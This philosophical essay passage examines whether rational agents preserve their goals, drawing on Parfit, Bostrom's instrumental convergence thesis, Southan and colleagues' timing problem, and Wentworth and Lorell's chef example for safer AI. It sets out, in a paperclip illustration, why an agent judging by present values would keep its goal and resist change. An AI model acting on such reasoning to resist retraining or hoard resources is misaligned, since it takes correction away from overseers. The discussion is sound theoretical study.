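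In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who tries to guard against a change of mind. He will inherit a large estate in several years. As a socialist, he wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the older man as someone else.

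This resembles a commitment device, but the runner who stakes money on going to the gym protects a goal she will still have when she is tired. The older Russian may think carefully, feel no temptation and sincerely believe that his younger self was foolish. The two may share no long-run view that could settle which of them is right.

Even the younger man should care why the older man changes his mind. If the older man learns that a corrupt official would seize the land from the peasants, giving it away no longer serves the younger man's own end, and the younger man should want his wife to revoke the document. If the older man has simply grown used to being rich, the younger man should want her to refuse. Under an unconditional promise, she would have to refuse in both cases. He would do better to ask her to revoke the document only if she believes that would help the peasants.

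Preserving a goal also requires some foresight. The Russian expects his ideals to fade, but people who expect to keep their present values will see no need to protect them, just as someone who is sure she will go to the gym sees no need for a penalty for skipping it.

### Is it irrational to drop an end?

Bostrom's argument assumes that an agent that abandons a goal makes a mistake about means. Southan, Ward and Semler deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), a paper about artificial agents. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, because it is meant to apply to agents with any ends.

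One of their examples, in a simplified form, concerns Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish, and she knows this. She doesn't press it. The argument that she has done nothing irrational has four steps:

1. An agent is means-irrational only if it fails to take a required means to an end that it has.
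2. On the first day, Marian has the goal, and she paints.
3. On the second day, she stops painting, but she no longer has the goal.
4. So at no time does she fail to take a required means to an end that she has.

Southan and colleagues claim that means-rationality alone doesn't forbid abandoning a goal. They don't deny that keeping a goal usually makes it easier to achieve, and they accept that keeping it is usually rational. They also don't predict that artificial agents will abandon their goals.

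A critic answers that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. At that point she still wants a blue wall, and she knows that the wall won't be blue unless she goes on wanting it. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to achieving it, and she fails to take that means while she still has the goal.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They reply that an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal if it will no longer have that goal when the failure occurs. Marian will have stopped caring about the wall by the time she fails to finish it, so she never fails to achieve a goal she still has. The critic responds that means-irrationality consists in failing to take the necessary means to a goal, not in failing to achieve it, and that Marian already fails to take those means on the first day.

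Part of the dispute is about what rationality requires. In *Instrumental Mythology*, Schroeder distinguishes two readings of the rule that people should take the means to their ends. On the *wide-scope* reading, a person can also obey the rule by giving up the end, as the student with the exam could by giving up on her degree. On the narrower reading, someone who has the end must take the means. Dropping an end looks much less objectionable on the wide-scope reading.

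Another objection comes from decision theory. An agent could judge its future in two ways:

Present values: maximise E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)]

Values at the time: maximise E[Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is what the agent values now, Vₜ is what it will value at time t, and E means the average over everything that might happen. Suppose a machine that values only paperclips makes 10 a day and will run for 100 days. It can carry on, or it can make today's 10 paperclips and then turn itself into a machine that values only cakes. By its present values, carrying on is worth 1,000 and changing is worth 10, so it will keep its goal.

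An agent that used the second rule would have no such reason. It would do best to switch at once to goals that are very easy to satisfy. For example, the machine could adopt the goal of having a floor and fully satisfy it for 100 days.

Southan and colleagues can accept that an agent built to judge the whole future by its present values will tend to preserve them. But it does so because of what it wants, and Bostrom's thesis was supposed to hold for rational agents whatever they want. Some readers reply that an agent that doesn't mind losing a goal never had it. On this view, a man who tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report, but who would happily stop wanting to, has at best a weak goal. The disagreement is then about what it takes to have a goal, which a theory of means can't settle.

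The delay objection seems right about planning. In the model from the start, a utility function scores outcomes, and an unpainted wall scores badly by Marian's present function whether or not she will care about it later. She does less for the wall than she should, given her ends when she decides, so she neglects a means. Southan and colleagues may still be right that she never breaks the rule on its wide-scope reading.

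Neither formula fits people very well. The first implies that the young Russian should ignore everything his older self will want, except where satisfying those wants would help the peasants. The second implies that he should adopt whichever goals are easiest to satisfy. Most people probably want something in between. They care whether their later selves will get what they want, but they also care what kind of people they will become.

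### The limits a means brings with it

Someone who can't predict her future ends can at least avoid making them harder to achieve. Pursuing something as a means limits what a person may do to get it, as in the earlier example of the baker who must not wreck the oven while fetching cocoa. Wentworth and Lorell extend the example to a restaurant, mainly to suggest how to build safer artificial agents.

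A chef cares only about her restaurant's long-term success. Tonight she bakes a chocolate cake that someone ordered, as a means to that success. She doesn't know what people will order tomorrow, so she tries not to waste ingredients or damage tools that future dishes might need. Since other chefs share the kitchen, she also puts the eggs back where they can find them, or tells them where the eggs are.

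Most work in the kitchen requires clean plates, free counter space and money. If the cake were the chef's end, she would have a reason to grab as much of these as she could, regardless of the effect on the other chefs. Because the cake is only a means, she has a reason to leave plenty for the others, and perhaps to wipe down a counter when she has a moment. So an agent can have a reason to hoard or to share resources that are useful for many ends, depending on whether it treats its task as an end.

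The student's later selves are in much the same position as the other chefs. If she wants to do well in her exams only as a means to a good life, she has a reason not to ruin her sleep, lose her friends or borrow heavily for a slightly better grade. She may want to be a musician or a parent at forty, and either would require some of what she had sacrificed. If the grade becomes an end for her, that goal alone gives her no reason to avoid these sacrifices.

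These limits protect only what the higher end requires. Wentworth and Lorell admit that the chef might not mind harming a taxi driver in another city. They hope that an artificial agent could respect the resources that nearly everyone needs, and so stay out of nearly everyone's way. As a direction for research, they suggest building a mind that has no final goal, only goals that come with such limits. But the chef respects the kitchen because she cares about the restaurant, and it isn't clear what would make a mind respect anything if it cared about nothing for its own sake.

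### What makes a life goal hold

Some people do keep an end for decades. The writer Lukas Gloor calls such an end a *life goal* if the person also tries not to lose it, pursues it in every part of her life, and looks for better ways to achieve it. If a doctor works hard to save lives in her hospital but never considers which career would save the most lives, or whether to give money to people dying of poverty, Gloor would say that she has a *life plan* rather than a life goal.

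Gloor thinks people usually adopt goals because the goals meet some need, such as status or company. A life goal lasts because the person comes to identify with it more than with the needs that led her to it. This is more likely if her early experience of living by it is good. If it made her miserable from the start, she would probably drop it before it became part of how she sees herself. Even a very committed person may give up a life goal if her circumstances become bad enough.

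On this account, people who lose a life goal lose part of their identity, and may later say that their past self feels like a different person. Parfit's young Russian asked his wife to think of him as a different person if he ever lost his ideals. Changing a life plan is easier than losing a life goal, and usually feels like growing up.

Gloor's account rests on introspection and examples, but research on ordinary goals points to other reasons why people persist. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2026), a review, notes that people's attachment to their chosen goals often looks irrational, as when they stick with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. It suggests that this attachment may also save mental effort, protect decisions from distraction and keep people motivated when no reward is in sight. That motivation would matter most for means whose benefits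 come late.

A goal that lasts isn't always good for the person who has it. Gloor imagines a woman with a fear of open spaces whose life goal is to have happy moments close to her house. She may have adopted this goal to cope with her fear, and keeping it could stop her from getting better. Life goals also bring stress and the possibility of failure, and at worst people use them to justify trampling on what others want.

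Some life goals allow for a change of mind. Gloor distinguishes goals whose content a person already knows, such as ending a particular disease, from goals that give only a method for finding the content. For example, a person might aim to do whatever she would think best after long reflection under good conditions. If she reflects and decides that art matters more than medicine, she is still following her goal.

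Such a goal survives only changes that come from the kind of reflection she trusts. If the law partner stopped caring about justice because she got tired and rich, that would be a loss by the standard of this goal. The goal may also leave it unclear what to pursue, because a person might reflect for years and still find several ways of life equally attractive. Gloor accepts that small differences in where that person started could then decide what they end up wanting.
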